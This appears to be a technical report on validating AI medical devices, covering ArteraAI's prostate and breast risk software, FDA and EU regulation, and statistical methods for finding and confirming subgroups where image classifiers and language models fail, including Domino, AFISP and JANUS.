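Artera validated the locked software on 886 patients from three US sites. All were at least 55 and had been diagnosed in 2005 or later with prostate cancer that had not spread. The study was retrospective, so the company could compare the software's categories with outcomes that had already happened.

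| Risk group | Patients | Metastases within 10 years | Estimated 10-year risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 528 | 13 | 3.3% (1.8–5.6) |
| Intermediate | 214 | 12 | 6.6% (3.6–10.8) |
| High | 144 | 30 | 28.1% (19.4–37.5) |
| All | 886 | 55 | 8.1% (6.1–10.4) |

The estimated risks are higher than the simple proportions because many patients had not yet been followed for ten years. In the high group, the estimated risk is 28%, while the simple proportion is 21% (30 of 144). Half of the patients without a metastasis had at most 8.2 years of follow-up. The Kaplan–Meier method accounts for this by calculating the risk in each period among the patients still under observation. It assumes that patients whose follow-up ended early had the same later risk as those who remained.

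The FDA based its conclusion on two comparisons with the overall risk. Risk was significantly higher in the high group and significantly lower in the low group, and the agency considered both differences clinically important. Its summary gives no minimum difference set in advance, whereas the MINDACT investigators had set a 92% threshold.

The study clearly separates the high-risk group from the others, but the boundary between low and intermediate risk is less certain. Comparing those two groups using the published intervals gives a P value of about 0.1. Deaths provide even less information about the boundary, since only two patients in each of these groups died of prostate cancer within ten years, compared with nine in the high-risk group. The boundary matters because a patient's category could influence whether he has treatment or active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer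 and treat it only if it progresses.

The risks also depend on the treatment patients received. In the validation study, 354 had surgery, 203 had radiotherapy and 314 had active surveillance. Among high-risk patients, the ten-year risk of metastasis was 23% after surgery and 33% after radiotherapy. Doctors and patients had chosen the treatments, and may have chosen radiotherapy for more advanced cancers, so the difference does not show that surgery works better. For the same reason, a low-risk result does not mean that a patient would do equally well without treatment. The estimated risk among the 234 low-risk patients on active surveillance was 2.4%, which is reassuring, but they were presumably chosen for it because their cancers looked less dangerous.

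A doctor also needs to know whether the software improves on the risk groups already in use. Urology Times (2025) reported that an ArteraAI test predicted outcomes 9.2% to 14.6% better, in relative terms, than standard tools. But Artera's commercial test combines images with clinical details, while the authorised software uses only images, so it may not have the same advantage.

### Seventy-two African American patients

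The validation study included 72 African American patients, and the software put 36 of them in the low-risk group. Those 36 had an estimated ten-year risk of metastasis of 9.0%, compared with 2.9% for the other 492 patients in the group. If the difference is real, a low-risk result greatly understates the risk for African American patients.

The 9.0% estimate for African American patients is based on two metastases, and its 95% interval runs from 1.3% to 26.3%. In the whole low-risk group, 13 patients had metastases. If African American patients had the same risk as the others, at least two of the 13 would be African American about 22% of the time, ignoring differences in follow-up. The data are therefore compatible with both equal risk and a risk several times higher in African American patients.

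The data don't clearly show that the software ranked African American patients correctly either. Their estimated risk was 9.0% in the low group, 8.7% in the intermediate group and 35.6% in the high group, with two metastases in each group. For the high group, the interval runs from 1.6% to 77.2%. The FDA nevertheless wrote that the analysis validated the categories in both African American and other patients. It added that doctors should take the small number of African American patients into account when using the risk estimates. That caution is justified, but the data are too sparse to validate the categories in African American patients.

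A larger study could settle the question. If the true risk for African American patients in the low-risk group is 9%, a one-sided 5% test against a 3% benchmark would need about 100 such patients, all followed for ten years, to have 80% power. With the same proportions as in Artera's study, that would mean enrolling about 2,500 patients in total. Deliberately recruiting more African American patients would make the study much cheaper.

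The main problem with this subgroup is low power rather than the winner's curse, because nobody picked it from a search. The special controls allow a developer to meet the subgroup analysis requirement with a study that has too few patients in the subgroup to provide much reassurance.

### The hormone-therapy claim

Many men who have radiotherapy for prostate cancer also take drugs that suppress testosterone, which most prostate cancers need to grow. This hormone therapy reduces the risk of metastasis, but it can cause hot flushes, loss of muscle and bone, and sexual problems. Most men with localised cancer never develop metastases even with radiotherapy alone, so a test that identified who benefits from hormone therapy could spare many men its side effects.

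Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, developed such a test with data from five randomised trials. They trained a neural network on more than 2.5 million small patches of biopsy images from four of the trials. It learned to recognise features of the tissue without any information about outcomes. They then used 2,024 patients from two of those four trials to train a second model, which combined image features with clinical data to score how much each patient would benefit from four months of hormone therapy.

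In the training data, all the patients from one trial had received hormone therapy and none from the other had. An apparent effect of the drugs in the second model could therefore have come from some other difference between the trials, such as the kind of patients enrolled.

The researchers set the cut-off at the 67th percentile of the scores, so that about a third of patients would be "positive". They chose it because it produced groups of a useful size and gave the largest difference in treatment effect between positive and negative patients in part of the development data. Choosing a cut-off for its large difference exaggerates that difference, so they needed fresh data to measure it.

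The researchers locked the model and then tested it on the fifth trial, RTOG 9408, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy alone or radiotherapy plus four months of hormone therapy. Stored slides were available for 1,594 of its 1,974 patients, or 81%. The researchers describe the two statisticians who ran the test as independent. Both were separate from the model's development, but the paper lists them as employees of Artera, the company that would profit from the model.

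| Model result | Patients | Metastasis at 15 years, radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) |
| Negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) |

The interaction test (P = 0.01) gave direct evidence that the effect of hormone therapy differed between the groups. Such evidence was missing for simvastatin in ARDS. The model was also prognostic, since without hormone therapy, patients it classed as positive had almost twice the rate of metastasis of those it classed as negative.

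Among positive patients, about ten men would need hormone therapy to prevent one metastasis over 15 years. Among negative patients, the estimated reduction in metastases was only half a percentage point, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 3.7 points. Spratt and colleagues concluded that more than 60% of the trial's intermediate-risk patients could have been spared hormone therapy, but that depends on how large a benefit a patient is prepared to give up. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely for negative patients, but it doesn't rule out a 3-point reduction, which could matter to a man who would accept four months of side effects for it.

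The choice of outcome also matters. The interaction was not statistically significant for overall survival (P = 0.23) or metastasis-free survival (P = 0.31). Spratt and colleagues note that 78% of the deaths in the trial were not from prostate cancer, so a difference in cancer deaths would be hard to see in either measure. That is a good reason to train the model on metastasis, but the trial did not show that the model identifies men who live longer because of hormone therapy.

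The study meets most of the conditions for using archived samples, but researchers still have to repeat the result in another trial. Replication would be especially useful because RTOG 9408 is old. Its patients had hardly any access to advanced molecular imaging, which can reveal small metastases, and pathologists have since changed how they grade tumours. The trial included 306 African American men, but Spratt and colleagues wrote that it lacked the statistical power to assess the model in them.

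### Where Artera sells the predictive test

*The ArteraAI Prostate De Novo* (2026), a blog post, describes two devices on two pathways. The authorised software estimates risk for men whose cancer has not spread. Artera's commercial prostate test also estimates risk, but adds advice about several treatments. A sample report from Artera gives men with intermediate-risk cancer a positive or negative result for short-term hormone therapy. In an earlier report, Artera told doctors that 68% of patients in a validation study were negative, "indicating they could avoid treatment". That wording is firmer than the confidence interval for negative patients allows.

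Artera has also sought a market for the predictive test in Australia. An application to MSAC, the committee that advises the Australian government on which medical services to fund, presents the test as a way to help decide on short-term hormone therapy. The application does not mean the committee accepts this claim.

Artera has extended the approach to other treatments. *Personalizing Androgen Deprivation Therapy in Patients With High-risk Localized Prostate Cancer* (Armstrong, 2023) reported a second model, tested in the trial RTOG 9202, that identified 34% of high-risk men as patients who might do as well on short-term hormone therapy as on long-term. The company also markets its test as a guide to using abiraterone, a stronger hormonal drug. CancerNetwork (2026) reported in May that Artera had launched a test for men whose cancer had already spread, a group outside the 2025 authorisation.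 The evidence it described was prognostic: estimated five-year survival was 83%, 58% and 39% in the low-, intermediate- and high-risk groups.

Each of these claims needs its own confirmation. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* calls AI tests of this kind promising but not fully ready for use, and notes that they often depend on later analyses of finished trials, which may not reflect how ordinary laboratories prepare and scan tissue.

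### ArteraAI Breast

In May 2026 the FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast, which estimates the risk of distant metastasis after surgery for early breast cancer. It is for patients with hormone-sensitive, HER2-negative tumours and cancer in few or no lymph nodes, roughly the same patients for whom doctors use Oncotype DX. The software combines slide images with the patient's age, tumour size and lymph-node status.

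Artera used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case ArteraAI Prostate. Evidence from prostate patients still could not replace evidence from breast patients, because the special controls require clinical data for the device's own intended use.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* explains how Artera chose a score of 30 as the cut-off between low and high risk. The company trained the model with data from four trials, then compared possible cut-offs in three sets of patients: 946 held out from the training data, 2,188 from NSABP B-14 and 1,198 from NSABP B-39. (B-14 also supplied the stored tumours used to confirm Oncotype DX.) Artera wanted groups that doctors could interpret and that would be large enough for a later validation study.

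That is a reasonable way to choose a cut-off for a prognostic test, but Artera did not choose 30 as the point above which chemotherapy starts to help.

Artera validated the software retrospectively on 1,271 patients from three US sites, although one site supplied 81% of them. At ten years, the estimated risk of metastasis was 2.8% (interval 1.6% to 4.7%) among the 827 low-risk patients and 16.6% (12.8% to 21.5%) among the 444 high-risk patients. The intervals do not overlap, so the two groups clearly differ in risk.

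The percentages on a patient's report are less well tested than the ranking. The software puts each score into one of four bands and reports how often patients in that band developed metastases in the validation study. For the highest band, the ten-year figure is 27.7%. These percentages come from the validation data, so the same data can't confirm them. A hospital whose patients or treatments differ from those at the main site would need its own data to check whether 27.7% is about right.

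The results by race again rest on few events:

| Risk group | White patients: metastases, 10-year risk (95% interval) | African American patients: metastases, 10-year risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 718, 2.8% (1.6–5.1) | 2 of 77, 3.2% (0.8–12.3) |
| High | 52 of 351, 20.1% (15.3–26.3) | 4 of 63, 6.4% (2.4–16.1) |

The FDA noted that, in each racial group, high-risk patients had a higher estimated risk than patients overall. This is a weak test because, even if the score contained no information about African American patients' risk, at least four of their six metastases would occur in the high-risk group about 25% of the time.

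There is also some sign that the software overstates the risk for African American patients in the high-risk group. Comparing their 6.4% with the 20.1% for White patients gives P of about 0.02 using the published intervals, or about 0.07 using the simple counts. This is one of several differences a reader could pick out of the tables, so it is only a reason to collect more data. The result for the prostate software raises the opposite concern, that it understates the risk for African American patients.

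### Changing a locked device

A device maker can use a predetermined change control plan to describe certain changes it plans to make to its software after authorisation and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The agency's August 2025 guidance on plans for AI devices recommends that companies also assess the benefits and risks of each change.

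Artera's plans are narrow. The prostate software's plan covers additional scanners, and the breast software's plan covers scanners and file formats. Neither lets Artera retrain the algorithm or move its cut-offs. The FDA warned that Artera must apply again if it departs from a plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

Changing the scanner can move patients between risk groups. In a test of the breast software, three laboratories scanned 50 tumour samples repeatedly on two scanner models. Three samples fell mostly in one risk category on the first model and mostly in the other on the second. One of these was low risk in 53% of scans on the first model and high risk in all scans on the second. Artera had deliberately included samples close to the cut-off, so such changes should be rarer in practice. But the category of a patient near the cut-off can depend on which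 scanner the laboratory uses, so the scanner is effectively part of the locked rule.

### US rules for AI devices in general

The special controls apply only to software that estimates cancer prognosis from images. For AI devices in general, the main document is the FDA's non-binding draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). It recommends what companies should include in an application and how they should manage a device throughout its life. It also recommends that they collect evidence on whether the device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, including groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age. The FDA intends to decide what testing each device needs based on its risk.

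The draft was still not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with drafting advice on generative AI.

Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the FDA also withdrew a 2017 document on how to evaluate medical software clinically. Withdrawing guidance does not change the law, but it leaves companies with less advice on what evidence to collect. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner planned to eliminate at least half of the agency's guidance on software and digital health, and wanted a new approach to AI with more emphasis on monitoring devices after they reach the market.

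Monitoring after authorisation can reveal a subgroup for which the software fails and which was too small to study beforehand, if someone records outcomes by group. It is a poor substitute for validation when the outcome takes ten years to appear. If African American patients the software rates as low-risk do have three times the expected risk, doctors could use it for many years before the excess became clear.

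In January 2026 the FDA also revised its guidance on which decision-support software counts as a medical device. Software that only helps a doctor reach a decision can avoid FDA review if it meets four conditions. ArteraAI Prostate doesn't qualify because one condition is that the software doesn't analyse medical images. A program that calculated a risk group from a patient's written records might meet all four, and its developer could then sell it without showing the FDA any validation data.

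The FDA is still asking what the rules should be for generative AI, such as a chatbot that answers medical questions. Its August 2026 discussion paper suggests testing a system on benchmarks and then confirming its performance clinically, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper sets no requirements, and the FDA is taking comments until 19 October.

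### European rules

EU law generally treats software that analyses tissue slides as an in vitro diagnostic device, and software that analyses scans taken from the body as a medical device. Manufacturers of both must provide clinical evidence, and for all but the lowest-risk products an independent organisation called a notified body must check it. The diagnostics regulation requires a clinical performance study, which can use stored samples, unless the manufacturer can justify relying on other data. The medical device regulation normally requires new clinical investigations only for implants and products in the highest risk class.

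The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Developers must test a system against measures and thresholds set beforehand. The test data must be sufficiently representative of the people doctors will use the system on, and the instructions must report performance for specific groups where appropriate. Like the FDA's special controls, the Act does not set a minimum number of people per group. The duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, because an amending law in July 2026 postponed them for AI in regulated products.

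### When stored data are enough

Neither US nor EU law requires a prospective study of every AI device. Whether independent retrospective data are enough depends largely on the claim. For a prognostic claim, they can be enough if the developer has locked the software, the original images still exist and the outcome records are reliable. ArteraAI Prostate meets these conditions. A prospective study would have taken at least ten years to measure ten-year risk, and by then laboratories might have replaced their scanners and Artera might have replaced the software.

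Developers need a prospective study when old records lack something the claim depends on. Hospitals may never have collected the data the software needs, or may have recorded the outcome only for patients doctors already suspected were ill. Old records also can't show how doctors will respond to the software. The FDA wrote that ArteraAI Prostate "may help in reducing under or over treatment", but the validation study did not test this, because no doctor in it used the software's result to choose a treatment.

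A predictive claim still needs a randomised trial, but it can be an old one, as RTOG 9408 was. A new trial could go further by assigning treatment according to the test, as MINDACT did with MammaPrint. Randomly assigning men with a negative result to radiotherapy with or without hormone therapy would show whether they can safely skip the drugs under current imaging and treatment. The trial would need about 1,900 men to detect a fall in metastases from 7.4% to 4.4% with 80% power at a two-sided 5% significance level, even if all of them stayed in the trial for 15 years.

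## Image classifiers: finding the groups on which a model fails

Developers can report a device's results by age, sex or race because hospitals record those characteristics. Medical images also fall into groups that nobody has recorded, and a classifier can fail on one of them while its overall results look good.

A well-known example is a classifier that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner reviewed the classifier's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then checked every collapsed lung in the test set for a drain. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues reported the results in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). The chance that the classifier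 ranked a collapsed lung above an image without one was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for lungs with a drain and 0.77 for lungs without.

The classifier had probably learned to recognise the drain, which was present in 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set. Patients without a drain have usually not had treatment yet, so a missed diagnosis is most dangerous for them. These figures are for one research model from the late 2010s and do not show how well current products perform.

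Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried listing the important groups in advance. A hip-fracture classifier found 98% of 643 fractures, but only 90% of the 38 that a radiologist had labelled as subtle. Because people can fail to think of the right groups in advance or to spot a pattern when looking through errors, the researchers tested whether a simple clustering program could help. Among the images of collapsed lungs, it produced one cluster with many errors, in which 17% of images showed a drain, and one with few errors, in which 84% did. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the program hardly separated the known groups.

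*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tested the drain explanation further by examining why classifiers detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. The gap was significant in the original data (P < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced the numbers of men and women with drains (P > 0.1). They concluded that drains caused much of the gap. The loss of significance does not by itself show that the gap closed, since a smaller one could remain.

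Faulty labels can also make a model appear to fail on a subgroup. In Oakden-Rayner's chest X-ray data, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and some images labelled "collapsed lung" were taken after treatment. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore repeats its main result on a second dataset, in which a radiologist outlined each collapsed lung.

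### Searching recorded features with an error budget

When the relevant characteristics are in the records, a program can search them directly. Slice Finder, built by Chung and colleagues, starts with groups defined by one feature, such as marital status, and adds features one at a time. It reports a group only if the model's average loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) differs between that group and everyone else. The difference must be statistically significant and large enough, as measured in standard deviations. In a test on a model that predicted income from census records, the largest group it reported was married people, who made up almost half of the data.

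Slice Finder cannot divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests, because that number is not known in advance. It instead uses alpha-investing, which treats the permitted error as a budget and aims to keep the expected number of false findings below a chosen fraction of the expected number of all findings. In the standard version, a test at level *a* reduces the budget by *a*/(1 − *a*) if its result is not significant, and a significant result adds to the budget. Suppose the budget starts at 0.05 and each significant result adds 0.05. A first test at the 2% level then leaves about 0.03 if its result is not significant and 0.10 if it is.

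Slice Finder uses its whole error budget on each test. With a budget of 0.05, it tests at about the 4.8% level and has no budget left if the result is not significant. It therefore tests the simplest and largest groups first, since a real difference is easier to detect in them.

However, the budget does not account for all of the searching. Slice Finder tests a group only if the observed difference is already large, and it uses the same data for both steps. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 standard deviations, and a group contains 28 of 984 cases. If the model is really no worse on this group, the observed difference still has about a 2% chance of reaching 0.4. Any group that reaches it will also pass a test at the 4.8% level. Among 1,000 such groups, about 20 would pass both checks, and each would add to the budget.

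This matters because searches often find small groups. Chung and colleagues' top five groups for a fraud detector included four with 27 to 29 transactions each, which they listed without testing for significance. An analyst would need new transactions to find out which of those groups the detector really does worse on.

### Grouping images by content and error

Slice Finder could not have found the patients without chest drains, because the records did not mention drains. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, proposed a search that works from the images themselves:

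1. A program such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. CLIP's developers trained it on pictures with captions, so similar images have similar embeddings, and a caption's embedding is close to that of a picture it fits.
2. A mixture model, related to the latent class analysis that researchers used for ARDS, sorts the images into groups. It favours groups whose images look alike and share the same true label and the same prediction.
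3. Domino averages the embeddings in each group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result.

The second step chooses the groups that maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,\bigl[P(y_i \mid S_j)\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)\bigr]^{\gamma}$$

Here S_j is group j, and z, y and ŷ are an image's embedding, true label and predicted label. A larger γ gives the labels and predictions more weight relative to how alike the images look, so the model is more likely to group images with the same kind of error.

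Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes how Domino's developers applied their method to a widely used image classifier. Two of the groups the method found suggested that the classifier was poor at recognising racing cars and cars photographed from the inside.

To measure how often Domino finds a real failure, Eyuboglu and colleagues needed models whose failures they already knew. They created 1,235 test settings with planted failures, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some settings they made a group rare in the training data or gave many of its members the wrong label. In others they made the correct label correlate with another feature, as collapsed lungs do with chest drains. They ran Domino on one set of data and applied the resulting groups, unchanged, to another.

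Domino found 36% of the planted groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On photographs, its top description was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of failure. But when the planted failure in photographs depended on a misleading feature, as with the chest drains, Domino did worse than a crude method that sorted images only by their true and predicted labels.

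### Methods since 2022

Newer methods have improved on Domino in tests with known failures. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) links each image to the images most like it, then looks for a set with high loss and many links within the set. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) applies to classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "blond hair", and then use them to predict the answer. It groups errors by the concepts that contributed to them. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) adds radiology reports and scan records to Domino's image embeddings.

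All three studies use precision at ten. This is the percentage of the ten images best fitting a reported group that belong to the planted or known failure group. Each range below covers the averages for different kinds of failure or different benchmarks.

| Method | Test | New method | Domino or its image-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold compactness | 886 public settings | 47–61% | 36–53% |
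| CB-SLICE | Four benchmarks, two known groups in each | 78–100% | 41–86% |
| Domino with images and scan records | Three planted failures in chest X-rays | 64–76% | 57–67% |

These percentages can't be compared directly with Domino's original 36%, which was the share of planted groups it found. A method can have an average precision of 50% by identifying half of the groups perfectly, or by returning groups that are all half right.

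The scores also overstate what an auditor could achieve. The researchers compare each known group with whichever reported group matches it best, whereas an auditor without the answers would have to decide which of the reported groups to believe. Nor does precision at ten measure false alarms, because every model in these tests has a failure to find. (Checks that use decoys, described in the next section, address this problem.)

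The results for chest X-rays are more modest than those for the simpler benchmarks. Liu and colleagues trained collapsed-lung classifiers to rely on tubes and other devices. Of all misclassified images, 47% belonged to the group they were looking for. Precision was 57% with images alone and 64% with scan records added, the best result from seven combinations of data. When wrong labels caused the failure, precision with images alone was no better than the group's share of all errors. Bhatia founded a company that audits medical AI.

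Each approach also has limits. CB-SLICE works only on classifiers built around named concepts, which someone has to supply. If "chest drain" is not among them, the method can't name it as a cause. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches a classifier to ignore differences irrelevant to its task. A search that relies on the classifier's embeddings may therefore miss failures caused by how the images were taken. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that most benchmarks test simple misleading associations, such as that between a bird and its background. They offer little evidence about tasks such as locating several objects in a street scene.

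### What people make of the groups

A developer who wants to collect more training images or warn users has to describe the failure subgroup in words. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could do this correctly from the output of two search algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot.

They trained a model to detect everyday objects in photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four groups from each algorithm and, for comparison, made four more by picking images at random from the model's mistakes. This gave 60 groups.

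The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, some from each of the three sources, without knowing which source each came from. For each group, they looked at up to 20 images with the errors marked, then wrote a description of where the model seemed to fail. They also marked the images that fitted the description and rated how hard it had been to write.

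The researchers then tested the 180 descriptions. For each one, they used CLIP to find images that might fit and checked them by hand, keeping up to 40. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical images of the same object. They left out 44 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each.

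| Source of the group | Correct descriptions (standard error) | Images fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% (6.7) | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% (7.9) | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% (6.8) | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and the groups of random mistakes was statistically significant. The random groups show how often people can guess a weakness just by looking at errors. Without them, PlaneSpot's 49% might have looked like good evidence that the algorithm helped.

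Students found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than the random ones, but a good fit did not make a description more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for all the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. The three students who saw the same group all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups, and gave three different descriptions for 30%.

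The study probably understates the uncertainty because the 136 tested descriptions were not independent. Each student wrote 12 descriptions, and three students described each group. The images used to check the descriptions also came from the pool that the algorithms had searched, so they were not strictly confirmation data. Leaving out descriptions with few matching images removed rare groups, which are often the ones an auditor most needs to find.

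### Confirming the group and its description

Because the algorithm searches for errors, it can return a group that looks coherent but suggests the wrong description. If a model misses the stop signs in some snowy photographs, an algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors may collect those photographs and leave out the snowy ones where the model succeeded. Someone who sees only the selected images will reasonably conclude that the model fails in snow.

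Confirmation therefore requires showing that the model still makes more errors on new images selected by the algorithm's locked rule, and that it also makes more errors on new images that fit the verbal description. In an invented example, a model misses 10% of stop signs overall but 40% in a group of 100 photographs found by the algorithm. Most of these photographs show snow, so the developer describes the group as "stop signs in snow", locks both the rule and the description, and then collects 5,000 new photographs.

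| New photographs | Number | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 500 (10%) |
| Selected by the algorithm's rule | 100 | 35 (35%) |
| Showing snow | 400 | 48 (12%) |
| Showing snow but not selected by the rule | 320 | 20 (6%) |

The group passes the first check. Its error rate has fallen from 40% to 35%, as expected from the winner's curse, but is still far above 10%. The description fails the second check, because the model misses only 12% of signs in snow, which is not significantly different from 10%. Although 80 of the 100 selected photographs show snow, the model does well on most other snowy photographs.

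The developer might look at the selected photographs again and notice that most show a partly covered sign, usually covered by snow. "Partly covered signs" is a new description based on these photographs, so the developer needs further photographs to test it. If the developer had acted on the first description, the company might have delayed its launch in snowy regions while the model kept missing signs behind leaves elsewhere.

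A group that passes only the first check can still be useful. Software could apply the algorithm's rule to each new image and send the selected images to a person, even if nobody knows what they have in common. But a warning to drivers or doctors needs a correct description of the group, because they can't see an embedding.

To test a description fairly, the people who decide which images fit it should not know which ones the model got wrong. The test should also include unusual examples. Johnson and colleagues looked for matches among the images CLIP ranked as most similar to each description, which may favour typical cases. They suggest that future tools also show users images that contradict their descriptions.

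Konforti and colleagues' work on bird photographs shows how a plausible description of a failure group can be too broad. The training data mostly showed land birds on land and water birds on water, so "land birds on water" was one of the known failure subgroups, but the classifier got about 80% of those photographs right. CB-SLICE linked one group of errors to the classifier mistaking land birds for medium-sized birds. About 94% of the photographs labelled as showing a medium-sized bird were of water birds, so this mistake pushed the classifier towards answering "water bird". Konforti and colleagues assessed newly found groups like this one only by inspection, so the explanation still needs testing on new photographs.

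### Bounding the error in many groups at once

An auditor with a list of groups fixed in advance can get valid results for all of them from one dataset. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès describe a method that calculates bounds on a model's performance in every group together. The basic idea is as follows:

1. The auditor measures the model's error rate in every group, using data that played no part in training the model.
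2. Software draws a new sample from those data at random, allowing repeats, and measures the error rates again.
3. It records the largest change in any group, after allowing for the fact that small groups vary more.
4. It repeats this many times and finds a margin that covers the largest change in 95% of the samples.

With about 95% probability, all the bounds are correct at once, so the auditor can choose any group after seeing the results without invalidating its bound. The auditor can flag a group as a failure subgroup if its lower bound is above the acceptable error rate, or certify that the model performs well enough in that group if its upper bound is below that rate.

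In the example with 40 separate groups of 100 cases, each with a true error rate of 10%, the worst group showed an error rate of about 16.5%. An ordinary one-sided 95% bound would put its true rate above 11.6%, wrongly suggesting a problem. The simultaneous margin of about 9 points lowers that bound to about 7.5%, which avoids the false alarm. But the same margin also raises upper bounds, so a group with an observed error rate of 4% could be certified only as being below 13%.

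If groups overlap, their error rates rise and fall together in the repeated samples, so the margin is smaller. This lets the method handle very large collections of groups, such as every possible age range. But the auditor has to define the collection without looking at the model's errors. For example, the auditor can use the method to test "X-rays without a chest drain" if someone has labelled the drains, but not to find out that drains matter.

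### AFISP: searching clinical records

A study of a search method called AFISP found that the program for predicting deterioration in hospital patients did worse on those with anaemia and lung disease. Subbaswamy and colleagues designed AFISP for clinical models, where the records contain many characteristics and the auditor does not know which combinations matter.

AFISP first looks for the set of patients, of a given size, on which the model performs worst. It then looks for short rules that describe those patients, such as "has anaemia and lung disease", and tests the model's performance in each resulting group. Starting from this set avoids testing every combination of features. The rules are easier to use than Domino's groups because a hospital can apply them directly to new records.

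The 13 failure subgroups that AFISP found for the deterioration program are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the search may have exaggerated how much worse the program performed in them, and the researchers could not test the rules outside one hospital network.

Even a confirmed difference may not mean that the program handles these patients badly. Its score of 0.986 over all hospital stays includes many easy comparisons between very ill patients and fairly healthy ones. Patients who all have anaemia and lung disease are more alike and so would be harder for any program to rank, which may explain some of the drop to 0.81. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure* addresses a similar problem by giving every demographic group the same mix of diagnoses and labels before comparing them. A hospital deciding whether to restrict the program would also need to know how well its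 doctors identify deteriorating patients in the same group without the program.

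## Language models: checking proposed failure patterns on held-out examples

Someone auditing a language model can often guess which properties of a question might make the model fail, such as its length or the number of facts the model must combine. Repantis and colleagues designed a procedure called JANUS to check such guesses. It takes a list of failure subgroups proposed by a person or a program and selects which to report, whereas Domino and AFISP search for unknown subgroups.

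### How JANUS works

The auditor begins with questions the model has already answered and a fixed rule for marking the answers. The audit has six steps:

1. The auditor divides the questions at random into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. Without looking at the errors in either set, the auditor fixes a list of yes/no properties, such as "needs three table lookups". Properties that nearly all or almost none of the questions have are dropped.
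3. For each property, software measures the error gap in the discovery set. This is the error rate among questions with the property minus the rate among the others.
4. The software makes decoys. It picks a property at random and shuffles its yes and no labels among the discovery questions. The decoy has as many yeses as the original but no real connection with the errors, so its gap shows what chance can produce.
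5. The software compares the sizes of the real and decoy gaps to set a threshold, and keeps every property whose gap reaches it.
6. It measures the gaps of those properties again in the holdout set. A pattern counts as confirmed if its gap has the same direction as before and is at least 10 percentage points.

To set the threshold, the software tries the size of each real gap in turn. At a threshold t, it counts the real properties R(t) and the decoys D(t) with gaps at least that large. With L real properties and K decoys, the estimated share of false patterns among those kept is

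$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(t)}{\max(1, R(t))}.$$

The numerator estimates how many of the L real properties would reach the threshold by chance. JANUS uses the smallest threshold at which the estimated share is 10% or less.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 200 discovery questions wrong. The auditor proposes ten properties, each present in half of the questions, and makes 200 decoys. The five largest gaps are 22, 18, 16, 12 and 8 points.

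| Threshold | Real properties reaching it | Decoys reaching it | Expected by chance among ten properties | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 points | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 points | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 16 points | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 7% |
| 12 points | 4 | 18 | 0.9 | 23% |
| 8 points | 5 | 56 | 2.8 | 56% |

The threshold is therefore 16 points, and three properties go on to the holdout set. If their gaps there are 14, 12 and 4 points in the original direction, JANUS confirms the first two.

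The 10% limit applies to an estimate, so more than 10% of the reported patterns could be false. In the example, the estimate at 22 points is zero only because no decoy happened to reach that level. A shuffled property would reach it roughly once in 1,000 tries, so usually none of the 200 decoys will.

### Six patterns in Claude Haiku 4.5

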